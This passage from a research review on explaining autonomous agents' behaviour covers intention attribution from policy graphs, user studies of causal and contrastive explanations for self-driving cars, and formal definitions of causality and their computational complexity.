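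Someone then has to guess what the agent is trying to do. Each guess, called a "desire", consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire in those states. The agent's "intention" in its current state is the probability that it will fulfil the desire, which the program calculates by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the desired action. These psychological terms describe patterns in behaviour, and the agent need not store a goal.

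Suppose a car is at a red light, and the proposed desire is to cross the junction by driving on when the light is green. The graph has three states: "red light", "green light" and "other road". According to the recordings, the car waits 80% of the time and turns off onto another road 20% of the time. When it waits, the light is green at the next observation 25% of the time. The edges from "red light" are therefore:

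| Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Green light | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |
| Wait | Red light | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| Turn off | Other road | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

When the light is green, the car always drives on, so its intention there is 1. On the other road it is 0, assuming that the car never comes back. At the red light, the car may have to wait for one observation, two or more, and the program adds up all the possibilities:

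I(red light) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

The user sets a "commitment threshold", the lowest probability at which the program may attribute an intention. The car's probability is just high enough to meet a threshold of 0.5, so the program answers "What do you intend to do?" with "Cross the junction."

To answer "Why did you wait?", the program checks whether waiting was expected to raise the intention. The expected value after waiting is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is higher than 0.5, so the car waited in order to cross. Turning off would have reduced the value to 0, so the program would classify it as unintentional unless someone had listed another desire that accounted for it.

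Montese and colleagues tried the method on 830 recordings of city driving, each about 20 seconds long. With a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute at least one desire to the car 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% chance that the car would fulfil it. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the most common desire by far was to stay in lane, while letting a pedestrian use a crossing came up only 1% of the time. The 92.0% is also an average of the graph's own intention values, not the result of a test on new recordings.

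In one recording, another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the car braked almost to a halt. According to the program, the car braked to further a lane change to the left, because braking had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The car probably braked to avoid a collision, but that was not on the list of desires. The user can at least tell from the tiny increase that something is missing, and Montese and colleagues plan to add more desires.

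A longer list wouldn't solve every problem. The car also appeared to "intend" to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time. An investigator would need to know whether it disregarded the sign or failed to detect it, and couldn't tell from its behaviour alone.

### Wanting an outcome and being able to reach it

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) identifies a flaw in the intention value, which combines how much the agent favours an outcome with how easily it can reach that outcome. Suppose a second car always waits at the red light. At the next observation, the light is green in 20% of cases and still red in 60%, and in the other 20% the police have sent the car down another road. The edges have the same probabilities as before, so this car's intention value is also 0.5, although it never chose to give up.

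Montese's proposed repair is to calculate a "potential intention" as well, which is the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. The first car could reach 1 by always waiting, because the light would eventually change. The second car already does the best it can:

| | Intention | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|
| First car, which sometimes turns off | 0.5 | 1 |
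| Second car, which the police sometimes divert | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gap between the two numbers shows that the first car could have done more to cross the junction.

The flaw also distorts the answer to "Why did you wait?" For the second car, the expected intention after waiting is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. Waiting brings no increase because the original value already assumes that the car will wait. The program then has to treat waiting as a gamble that might succeed, even though no car could be more committed to crossing.

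An earlier experiment by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues showed signs of the problem. They tested the method on a video game in which two agents cook and deliver soup, and included an agent that moved at random. In a few rare states this agent appeared very likely to fulfil its "intentions", because even random moves would eventually do so. The agent wasn't trying to do anything, so these high probabilities reflected the layout of the kitchen.

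Other researchers separated the two factors before Montese did. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) calculates an "intention-quotient" and, separately, the agent's "scope of agency". It draws a conclusion only if the scope of agency is large enough, and proposes generating counterfactual scenarios when there is too little evidence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) represents feasibility by the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching the goal. The minimum is a useful addition to Montese's repair because, if a car would probably cross the junction even while trying not to, the crossing is poor evidence of what it was trying to do.

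The potential intention also needs data on actions the agent may rarely take. If the first car had never waited at a red light, its recordings couldn't show what waiting would achieve. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with "why not?" questions, and think counterfactual answers probably require a causal model.

### Are purposes causes?

Some researchers hold that citing a purpose names a cause. *Active Inference* (2026) follows a standard philosophical account in which an agent acts intentionally when its beliefs and desires cause its behaviour. An adequate explanation therefore has to identify those beliefs and desires. Montese likewise describes explanation as selecting and presenting causal factors. She uses a "ladder of intentions" that runs from the designer's intentions down to the agent's action, with each level causing the one below.

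When a car waits in order to cross a junction, its present goal of crossing could be what causes it to wait. This is a reply to the objection that a purpose can't be a cause because it lies in the future and may never be achieved, as when the police divert the car. The reply works well for a belief-desire-intention program, because a developer can delete the goal and see whether the car still waits.

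Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues lean towards treating purposes as a separate kind of explanation, since they contrast what an action was for with what caused it. They aren't entirely consistent, because a later version of their work, *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), calls the end for which an agent acts a "root cause". It also concedes that some agents may have no explicit intentions, and that attributing intentions to them may not be formally correct. Its defence is that people explain behaviour this way all the time and find it useful. Studies also suggest that people like explanations that give a purpose.

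That is a good reason to offer such explanations, but not to call them causal. In a policy graph, "the car intends to cross" means only that the car will probably cross. Citing this intention as the cause of the car's waiting is nearly circular, because the program calculated the intention from behaviour that includes the waiting. A purpose is much more plausibly a cause if the agent stores it and the decision depends on it.

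### What the tree has to record

The dispute affects how to design a tree of events. In Foldvik's event tree, an event's parent must come before it. If a purpose is a cause inside the agent, the tree can include an event such as "adopted the goal of crossing the junction" and place the decision to wait beneath it. If the purpose is the crossing itself, it comes after the decision and may never happen, so it can't be the parent. The tree would then need a second type of link, from an action to its intended outcome.

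Rules raise a similar problem. A traffic law isn't an event, so it has no place on a branch ordered by time, but "the program checked the rule about red lights" does. The data required therefore depend on what the answer claims:

| Answer | Data needed if it names no cause | Data needed if it names a cause |
|---|---|---|
| "We are waiting." | The action and its time | Not applicable |
| "We are waiting because the law requires it." | The rule, the facts that made it apply, and whether the action complied | Also the program's check of the rule, its priority over other rules, and the effect on the decision |
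| "We are waiting in order to cross." | Many recordings of the agent's behaviour, and a list of possible purposes | The goal the agent had at the time, and its effect on the decision |

The data in the last column are available only if the agent's program contains explicit rules or goals. If the agent is a neural network without them, a more detailed log of its behaviour would improve the estimates in a policy graph but wouldn't show that the network had a goal.

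## Whether causal explanations help people more than non-causal ones

Causal explanations need more data than plain descriptions, and the extra data is easier to justify if they also help people more. The most direct test of whether they do is Omeiza's online experiment with 101 people in Britain.

Each participant looked at 24 driving scenarios, each a short sequence of drawings with captions that they were asked to imagine came from the self-driving car. Everyone saw the same drawings, but the captions answered "why", "why not", "what if" or "what", depending on the participant's group. Some scenarios showed ordinary driving, and others showed near misses, collisions or emergency vehicles. Omeiza made the cars drive on the right and invented new road signs, so that experienced British drivers would have less of an advantage.

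Participants then took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Ten asked who had broken a road rule, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which of four statements best fitted a scenario. Someone who guessed every answer would score about 7.5. Participants also rated the explanations on qualities such as clarity and completeness.

| Captions answered | People | Average quiz score (out of 30) | Standard deviation | Average rating (out of 5) |
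|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 4.43 | 3.34 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.94 | 2.83 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.12 | 3.25 |

Quiz scores differed significantly between groups (F(3, 97) = 8.011, p < 0.001). But the group given "what if" explanations, which are causal, scored slightly below the group given non-causal "what" explanations. Omeiza reports significant gaps in overall score only between the "why not" group and the two lowest groups.

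The three causal groups had a combined average of 17.8, compared with 16.1 for the non-causal group. Without the "why not" group, the causal average falls to 16.7, which removes most of the advantage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contrastive explanations help people, but weak evidence that causal explanations in general do.

Plain "why" captions did better than "what" captions in the collision scenarios (p = 0.04). In ordinary driving and near misses, the type of explanation made no significant difference. A larger study might find a difference, but these results give little reason to think that a passenger on an uneventful journey needs more than a description.

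### Why the contrastive captions did so well

Omeiza wrote the captions by hand from templates, so the experiment didn't test the observation-rule-action tree. The templates also gave the "why not" group more information. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" template required an emphatic statement of the road rule. The "why" template required only a mention of the offence, and the other two didn't mention rules. Since a third of the quiz was about who had broken a rule, the "why not" group may have done well partly because it had learned the rules from its captions.

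The emergency scenarios allow a fairer comparison because the "why" and "why not" templates both required the circumstances and a justification. The "why not" group still scored significantly higher (p < 0.001). It also predicted the car's next action better than each of the other three groups. So the contrast itself may help, perhaps because it makes people think about the action the car rejected. But the finished captions may have differed in ways the templates don't show.

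The control group's captions were supposed to give no reasons, but the thesis's sample caption for this group, quoted in the introduction, mentions stopping to avoid a collision. If many of the captions gave a purpose like this, the "non-causal" group was getting reasons too, and the experiment would understate the benefit of causal answers.

The poor result for "what if" is surprising because counterfactual explanations have done well elsewhere. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Celar and Byrne on a program that judges whether someone is over the drink-drive limit. Participants who read that the person would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol found the explanation more satisfying than those who read that five units had put the person over it. According to Gyevnar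 and colleagues, counterfactuals have also helped people predict what such systems will do.

Omeiza's template for "what if" captions gives the outcome of a different action, as in "If we go, we will run a red light," whereas Celar and Byrne's counterfactual specifies what would have changed the decision. A passenger trying to predict the car's behaviour needs to know what would make it go, and Omeiza's template leaves that out. The low score may therefore reflect the template, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals are unhelpful.

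### Which answers people like

Causal explanations improve ratings more than quiz scores. Participants in Omeiza's experiment rated "why" and "why not" captions significantly higher than "what" captions. Some people in the "what" group complained that the captions were too short and gave no reasons, although others liked their brevity.

People did not learn the most from the captions they rated highest. The "why" group rated its captions higher than the "why not" group did (p = 0.048), even though it scored lower on the quiz on average. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and quiz scores was weak and just short of significant (ρ = 0.19, p = 0.051). These results are a reason for caution about the many studies that measure only people's opinions of an explanation, including the motorway study by Nashed and Goldman and the shopping-robot study by Kasenberg and colleagues.

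Gyevnar and colleagues ran a much larger study of this kind. They first showed 54 people short animations of driving, drawn from a set of 14, and asked them to write about one car's behaviour in response to four prompts:

| Prompt | What the writer had to do |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | Describe the car's actions |
| Mechanistic | Explain how the car was influenced to take them |
| Teleological | Explain why it took them over others to reach its goal |
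| Counterfactual | Describe changes that would make it act differently |

Another 382 people then rated the explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues combined the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality. Mechanistic explanations scored 0.10 higher than counterfactual ones, and teleological explanations scored 0.09 higher. These differences are reliable but very small. Ratings of how much the explanations helped people judge when to trust the car differed even less.

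Quality varied far more within each type of explanation than between types. For example, two writers answered the teleological prompt about a car that turned right and then stopped at a crossing. One wrote that the car wanted to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe, and raters gave this 4.8 out of 5. The other wrote "It just followed the directions" and got 2.06. A designer would therefore probably gain more from improving an explanation's content than from switching to another type.

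The best predictor of a high rating was how strongly raters felt that an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This held even for explanations written in response to the other prompts. It made no difference whether the writers believed a person or a computer was driving. However, Gyevnar and colleagues didn't vary the amount of purpose in otherwise identical sentences, so careful writers may have been more likely to mention purposes.

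How to interpret this result depends on whether purposes are causes, which the previous section describes as disputed. If they are not, then non-causal explanations did just as well as mechanistic ones. If they are, the study didn't compare causal explanations with non-causal ones, because nobody rated the descriptions. Gyevnar and colleagues left those out because the descriptive prompt hadn't asked for causes.

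Many writers had given reasons anyway. Gyevnar and colleagues found words that suggest a purpose, such as "wait to" and "in order to", in 138 of the 361 descriptions (38%). For example, one writer reported that the car waited for pedestrians to cross before moving forward. Omeiza's sample "what" caption also included a purpose. People seem to find it hard to describe driving without explaining it. This suggests that strictly non-causal answers would sound unnatural in conversation, and it also makes them hard to test.

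### Trust can fall for good reasons

Omeiza asked participants to rate their trust in self-driving cars before and after they saw the captions. Most of the ratings fell, and they fell furthest in the "what" group, but the differences between groups weren't significant. Changes in trust had almost no correlation with how well participants understood the car, as measured by their quiz scores (ρ = 0.037).

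The fall in trust is hard to interpret because the questions changed. The first questionnaire asked people whether they were currently confident in self-driving cars, while the second asked whether their confidence had increased. Someone who was confident throughout could agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. The scenarios also included collisions, which one participant said a self-driving car ought to avoid more often, so trust may have fallen because of the driving rather than the captions.

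Other findings on trust are mixed. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper about when an in-car assistant should speak, cites one earlier study for the claim that explaining why a vehicle acts can improve understanding and trust more than describing the action. Omeiza's literature review includes an experiment by Ha and colleagues comparing "simple" explanations with "attributional" ones. The attributional explanations led to the most trust when people felt the risk was high. But the review also includes a simulator study by Schneider and colleagues in which explanations had no effect on users' experience of the ride.

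Winikoff tested the explanations from goal-plan trees on people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each machine. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. After removing people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently, Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses.

Everyone in the study read what the machine had done, including the group that received no explanation. That group had, in effect, a non-causal description, although it came from the experimenter and not from the machine. Winikoff's study is therefore a second test of causal against non-causal answers, and the causal answers had no clear advantage. These are the median trust ratings out of 5:

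| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the two medians for full explanations are swapped, but they are the lowest either way. People who read contrastive explanations trusted both machines significantly more than people who read full ones did. Neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations.

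Winikoff also asked participants whether the machine had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less likely to think so than people who had read none. The contrastive explanations didn't have this effect, but they didn't make people more likely to think so either.

Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. Some of them also stated the obvious. When the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, the contrastive explanation was that it didn't have a mixer. The full explanation added that it wanted to make pancake mix and wanted to make pancakes. Winikoff also mentions a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, possibly because people already knew what the explanations told them.

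Odd wording may also have contributed. In one of the two scenarios where full explanations did worse than none, the drone had agreed to guide a rescue worker but had a low battery, so it flew towards a charging station. One of the reasons in its full explanation was that it had received no new requests, which could easily confuse a reader who had just learned about the rescue worker's request.

At the end of the study, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. The low-battery drone shows why the shorter, contrastive explanation wasn't always better. The drone said it flew towards the charging station, instead of charging, "because I was not at the charging station". This is correct for the chosen foil, but few people would ask that question,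 and the answer leaves out the low battery. A contrastive explanation needs the right foil, and the participants didn't get to choose it.

Trust rose slightly in an experiment that Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked 200 people in the United States to rate causal explanations that a program had generated by simulating alternative versions of events. Participants saw these alongside the best-rated explanations that other people had written for the same scenes. Half the participants saw the generated explanations in bold.

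Overall, people rated the generated explanations about as highly as the human-written ones, and slightly higher when nothing was in bold. This is impressive for a program, especially since the human-written explanations were a selection of the best. But the experiment compared two sources of explanations and had no group that read only descriptions.

Half the participants answered questions about trust before rating the explanations, and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but significant difference. That group had read a mixture of human and generated explanations and had spent longer thinking about the scenes, so the rise can't be credited to the program alone. People who rated the generated explanations highly reported more trust, but people who already trust self-driving cars may also rate their explanations more generously. Gyevnar and colleagues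 acknowledge that trust remained low. Several participants had indicated they wanted the car to drive more cautiously, which an explanation can do little to address.

### When the car gets it wrong

The explanations in these studies were mostly accurate, or at least plausible. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when they aren't. Each of 39 people took three rides of about four minutes, in varying order, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. A tree-based program, with fixed rules as a backup, produced the explanations, which the researchers then edited.

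On one ride the explanations were vague. Every traffic light was a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle", so a passenger couldn't tell whether the car had identified them correctly. On the other two rides the explanations were specific, with either few or many mistakes. The car might call a pedestrian a cyclist, for example, or announce that it was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when in fact the light was green. The mistakes never affected the driving. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7 after each ride:

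| Ride | Explanations with mistakes | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few mistakes | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many mistakes | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The ride with many mistakes made people significantly more anxious than either of the others. It also made them feel less safe than the ride with few mistakes. It made them want to take over significantly more than the vague ride did, but not significantly more than the ride with few mistakes. Participants couldn't take over, so the study measured only how much they wanted to.

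Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations if the car perceives its surroundings accurately. The safety ratings don't support this, because the ride with vague explanations and the ride with few mistakes differed by only 0.04 points. The written comments support it better, since ten people described the specific explanations with few mistakes as plausible and two said the same of the vague ones. Six people found the vague explanations unintelligible.

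All three rides included causal explanations, so the experiment can't show whether descriptions would have been better. It suggests that accuracy matters more than detail. Some of the mistakes were in plain announcements, such as "van ahead on my lane" when the vehicle was a car. Hearing about a nearby cyclist may reassure a nervous passenger, but probably not if the "cyclist" is clearly a pedestrian. "We are stopping" avoids this risk because it doesn't mention anything the car might have misidentified.

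Vague explanations aren't always in the passenger's interest. One participant felt less anxious on the vague ride because words like "vehicle" gave the impression that the car understood its surroundings better. That impression could be false, since the vague wording would have hidden any mistakes. The anxiety on the ride with many mistakes turned out to be unnecessary only because the researchers had made the mistakes harmless. A passenger who hears that a working traffic light is switched off has good reason to worry about the next junction.

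### Where the results agree and clash

The strongest agreement is between Omeiza's quiz study and Winikoff's, which both found that liking an explanation is different from benefiting from it. A developer who picks explanations by popularity alone could easily pick ones that don't help people.

Contrastive explanations also look promising in both studies, although the studies used different measures. Omeiza found that they improved understanding but not trust. Winikoff found that they led to more trust than full explanations did, but measured understanding only by asking people whether they felt they understood the machine, and found a difference in just one of six scenarios.

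The findings conflict most clearly on whether giving reasons increases trust. It did in the study cited by *When2Talk* and, under high risk, in Ha and colleagues' experiment, but not in Omeiza's or Winikoff's. This may be partly because participants saw the machines behave differently. Omeiza's car sometimes crashed, so more trust in it would have been questionable, whereas Winikoff's robot and drone behaved sensibly, so more trust would have been welcome.

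Of these experiments comparing causal and non-causal answers, only Omeiza's measured understanding with an objective test. Its result for plain "why" answers is encouraging but inconclusive. For now, the case for adding a reason to every announcement is weak, but there is a stronger case for giving a contrastive answer, particularly after a collision or when an emergency vehicle is involved.

### An experiment that could settle it

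A better experiment would separate the effect of giving a reason from the effects of the extra length and restated rules that have accompanied reasons so far. Passengers could ride in a simulated car controlled by the researchers' own program, such as the behaviour tree in the introduction, so that the true cause of every stop would be known. One group would hear only descriptions. Other groups would hear a plain cause, a contrastive answer, a counterfactual or a purpose.

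The descriptions would have to contain the same facts as the causal answers. For example, one group might hear "We are stopping. The light is red," and another "We are stopping because the light is red." If both groups did equally well, that would mean passengers need the facts and can infer the causal link themselves. A third group should hear an empty reason, such as "We are stopping because we need to stop." Omeiza and colleagues point to research in which such placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones, so some of the benefit may come from hearing any reason at all.

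The main test should be whether passengers can predict what the car will do in a new situation. For example, if the light turns green but the car ahead doesn't move, someone who has understood the program will expect to keep waiting. Questions about trust would be useful only if some passengers rode in a reliable car and others in a faulty one. A good explanation should raise trust in the reliable car and lower it in the faulty one.

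The groups would also need to be larger than Omeiza's, which had 27 and 26 people. If the true difference between "why" and "what" is the 1.7 points that Omeiza found, and scores vary as much as they did in that quiz, researchers would need about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Finally, some passengers should hear a plausible but false cause. For example, the car might stop for a red light but tell them it stopped for the car ahead. If the car ahead drives off while the light is still red, these passengers will probably wrongly expect to move. If they predict the car's behaviour less well than passengers who heard only "We are stopping", then a causal explanation can be worse than a non-causal one, and its value depends on whether the stated cause is the real one.

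## Whether the reported cause was the real one

A passenger can't tell a true cause from a plausible false one just by listening, so a proof would help. Any proof needs a definition of "cause", and the junction is a hard case for definitions. The self-driving car stops if the light is red or the car ahead is stationary (S = R ∨ C), and both conditions are true.

A decision path gives as the cause whichever condition the tree tested first. The legal "but for" test counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. As the introduction showed, neither the red light nor the stationary car passes this test.

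### Three versions of one definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution is to apply the "but for" test in a situation slightly different from the real one. They published a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a third version. All three have the same outline:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
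2. Changing the cause would have prevented the effect, possibly with some other variables fixed at particular values.
3. The cause has no unnecessary parts. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.

In symbols, the core of the second condition is that there are other variables W, values w for them and an alternative value x′ for the cause X such that

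[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

This means that if X were x′ and W were w, the effect φ would not happen. The versions differ in the values they allow for W:

- **Original:** W can take any values. However, X's actual value must still produce the effect when W is fixed at w, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
- **Updated:** The same applies, but X's actual value must also produce the effect when only some of the variables in W are fixed at w.
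- **Modified:** W can take only the values it actually had, which makes the extra check unnecessary.

The choice matters at the junction:

| Candidate | Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | A cause. With C = 0, changing R from 1 to 0 changes S from 1 to 0. | Not a cause alone. C is 1 in reality, so S = 1 whatever R is. |
| Stationary car | A cause, for the same reason. | Not a cause alone, for the same reason. |
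| Both together | Not a cause, because each is enough alone. | A cause. Changing both gives S = 0, and changing just one doesn't. |

Under the modified definition, the red light and the stationary car are each "part of a cause". Halpern says that what people call causes in everyday language often corresponds to these parts. He also proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two definitions. So at the junction, the choice of definition affects how a program groups the events but not which events it lists. Nashed and colleagues' method lists the two events separately, while Love and colleagues' search returns them as a pair.

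Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. A proof that a method finds only real causes therefore relies on a particular definition, and someone who prefers another can reject the result without disputing the mathematics.

### Two models that predict the same stops

The equation S = R ∨ C treats the light and the car ahead alike, but the behaviour tree in the introduction never checks the road when the light is red. In a well-known philosophical example with the same structure, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later, but most people would say that only Suzy's throw was a cause. To get this answer, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

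The same method works for the car. Let L be 1 if the check on the light stops the car, and let B be 1 if the check on the road stops it:

```
L = R
B = C ∧ ¬L
S = L ∨ B
```

In reality, L = 1 and B = 0. The modified definition allows B to be held at 0 while the light turns green. Then L = 0 and S = 0, so the red light is a cause on its own. Removing the stationary car leaves L = 1 and S = 1, and fixing other variables at their actual values doesn't change S. The stationary car is therefore neither a cause nor part of one, which is the right answer for this program.

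Reading out the path through the behaviour tree is justified because the program ran the tests in that order when it made its decision. A surrogate decision tree lacks this justification because the learning algorithm chose the order of its tests.

The definition gave the right cause here only because the model included the program's two checks. If the model had been S = R ∨ C, the definition, correctly applied, would have counted the stationary car as part of a cause. Both models predict the same stops for every combination of light and traffic, so recordings of the car's driving could not show which one is right. An investigator would need the program or a trace of what it did.

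Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) make this point more generally in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*. They note that observations almost never determine a structural causal model, because different models can fit the same data but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise.

Their own method scores each variable's contribution to an outcome. The scores are Shapley values, like the ones Omeiza used, but are computed from counterfactuals in a causal model. They prove two guarantees that resemble soundness and completeness. The first is that a variable that couldn't have affected the outcome gets a score of zero. The second is that, in almost all models, a variable gets a non-zero score if any other method with the first guarantee would give it one. At the junction, with S = R ∨ C, changing either event alone has no effect, so the two events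 equally share the effect of changing both. The guarantees still depend on having the right model.

### What the listener already knows

A true cause can still be a useless answer. A passenger who is looking at the red light learns nothing from "the light is red". Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore define an explanation relative to the situations that the listener considers possible. It has to meet four conditions:

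1. The event to be explained happened in all of those situations.
2. The explanation is enough to cause the event in every one of those situations where the explanation is true.
3. It has no unnecessary parts.
4. The listener considers it possible that the explanation is true and possible that it is false.

Suppose that the passenger knows the equation S = R ∨ C and has felt the car stop. Under the original definition of a cause, these are the possible explanations:

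| What else the passenger knows | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The light is red; or the car ahead is stationary |
| The light is red | The car ahead is stationary |
| The light is red and the car ahead is stationary | None |

If the car runs the behaviour tree, the second row has no explanation either, because the stationary car wasn't a cause and the passenger already knows about the light.

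But the passenger might not know how the car works. Halpern and Pearl's general definition allows an explanation to include part of the causal model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a Mr Johansson, who worked in asbestos manufacturing for years and has lung cancer. If the listener already knows about his job, the explanation only needs to include the link between asbestos and cancer, and vice versa. Similarly, a passenger who can see the red light might need only the rule that the car stops at red lights. Omeiza's sentences include both the observation and the rule, so one of them will often be redundant.

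Halpern and Pearl also define partial explanations, which meet the second condition in only some of the situations where they are true. The "goodness" of a partial explanation is the probability that it was a cause, given that it is true. Suppose a passenger in the behaviour-tree car knows only that it has stopped. If the light is red nine times out of ten when the car ahead is stationary, "the car ahead is stationary" is a plausible explanation but has a goodness of only 0.1, while "the light is red" has a goodness of 1.

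The basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. "The light is red" could count as an explanation for a passenger with closed eyes even if the light were green. Halpern and Pearl say that truth would be easy to add as a condition, and a program that explains a real car's decisions would need that condition.

### How hard it is to find causes

Trying one change to a causal model is easy, but there can be a huge number of combinations to try. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2002) summarises how hard it is to decide whether something is a cause under the original definition. If every variable has only two values, the problem is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. With more values per variable, the problem belongs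 to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder still.

These results assume that a cause is always a single event, which is true under the original definition. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a cause can be several events under the updated definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, then found that the updated definition puts the problem in another class, D₂ᵖ. A program must answer a Σ₂ᵖ question and also one of the opposite kind, to check that no smaller set of events would do. The modified definition is easier to apply than either of the others because it requires the same two kinds of question, but at the level of NP.

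Eiter and Lukasiewicz also found classes of models for which the problem is tractable, meaning the running time grows only as a power of the model's size. In one class, the arrows between the variables form a directed tree and the model meets some further restrictions. A program can check in linear time whether the arrows form such a tree before it tries the fast method.

The plain junction model is a tree, with arrows to the stop from the light and from the car ahead. But if the driver ahead is waiting for the same light, the light affects the stop both directly and through the car ahead. A tree allows only one route between two variables, so this model is excluded. The model with two checks is excluded too, because the check on the light affects the stop directly and also determines whether the road check can stop the car.

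An agent with a tree-shaped program therefore needn't have a tree-shaped causal graph. The graph that Love and colleagues built from a behaviour tree had 177 nodes and 406 arrows, whereas a tree with 177 nodes has 176 arrows. Foldvik's event tree is tree-shaped only because it allows each event a single parent.

Another of Eiter and Lukasiewicz's classes, layered graphs, looks more useful for agents. The variables in a layered graph are divided into a chain of layers, which often correspond to steps in time. Love and colleagues' graph has a separate copy of each variable for each stage, so it might fit this pattern, although the fast method again requires further restrictions. Eiter and Lukasiewicz also show how to remove irrelevant variables, such as those with no path to the effect, before the search begins.

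These results describe the worst case, and a typical question may be much easier. Love and colleagues' search, which uses a simpler test than the Halpern–Pearl definitions, never took longer than 1.3 seconds. The worst-case results are more of a concern for anyone who promises to find every cause in a large model with many routes between variables.

### Causes in a tree of possible histories

The situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions, avoids the search through combinations by following a history step by step. It represents all possible histories as a tree. The root is the initial situation, each branch is an action, and each node is the situation after the actions leading to it. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023) use the situation calculus in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* to define the causes of what agents do and intend.

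A program finds the causes of an effect by searching the history for the action that made the effect true and was not later undone. It then adds the earlier actions that made this action possible or caused it to have that effect. The effect can be a change in an agent's knowledge or intentions, so the program can also trace the agent's reasons. If an action explains the behaviour, whatever caused the agent to intend that action also explains it.

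In their example, there is a thunderstorm at a location that a rescue drone usually flies through on the way to its destination. A controller tells the drone about the storm, then asks it to visit a different location, and the drone goes. Someone asks why it went there. The direct cause is the drone's flight to that location. The intention behind the flight came from the controller's request, so the request is also an explanation. The explanation correctly leaves out a similar request to a second drone.

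The explanation ends with the request and doesn't mention the storm, which was presumably why the controller made it. Most people would want to hear about the storm, especially if they had asked why the drone didn't take its usual route.

The definition gives a clear but possibly wrong answer at the junction. Suppose the car ahead breaks down, the light then turns red and the self-driving car stops. If the logic specifies only that the self-driving car stops when the light is red or the car ahead is stationary, the breakdown counts as the cause because it made that condition true before the light changed. But a car with the behaviour tree checks the light first, so it stopped because of the light. To identify the right cause, the history would have to include the program's checks as well as events on the road.

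Rostamigiv and Khan acknowledge that their method requires every action to have a predictable and fully observable result, and the history to be a single sequence, so two things can't happen at once. They also acknowledge that it finds what made something true but not what kept it true, so it could explain why the car stopped but not why it was still waiting a minute later. The program relies on a separate module, which they treat as a black box, to recognise the intention behind each action. For a belief-desire-intention program, a developer could read the intention from the trace instead.

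### Proving that people can work out the cause

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, start from the people who need an explanation. They treat explainability as a requirement on a whole system, which engineers can check before anyone uses it. Their main requirement is

□(ψ → ∃X. Kₐ(X causes ψ))

The symbol □ means "at all times", ∃X means "there is some X", and Kₐ means "agent a knows that". The formula requires that whenever ψ happens, agent a knows of something that caused it. X can only be one of the agent's own actions, because the aim is to tell people what they could have done differently.

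Here, the agent "knows" something if it is true in every possible run of the system that would have looked the same to the agent so far.

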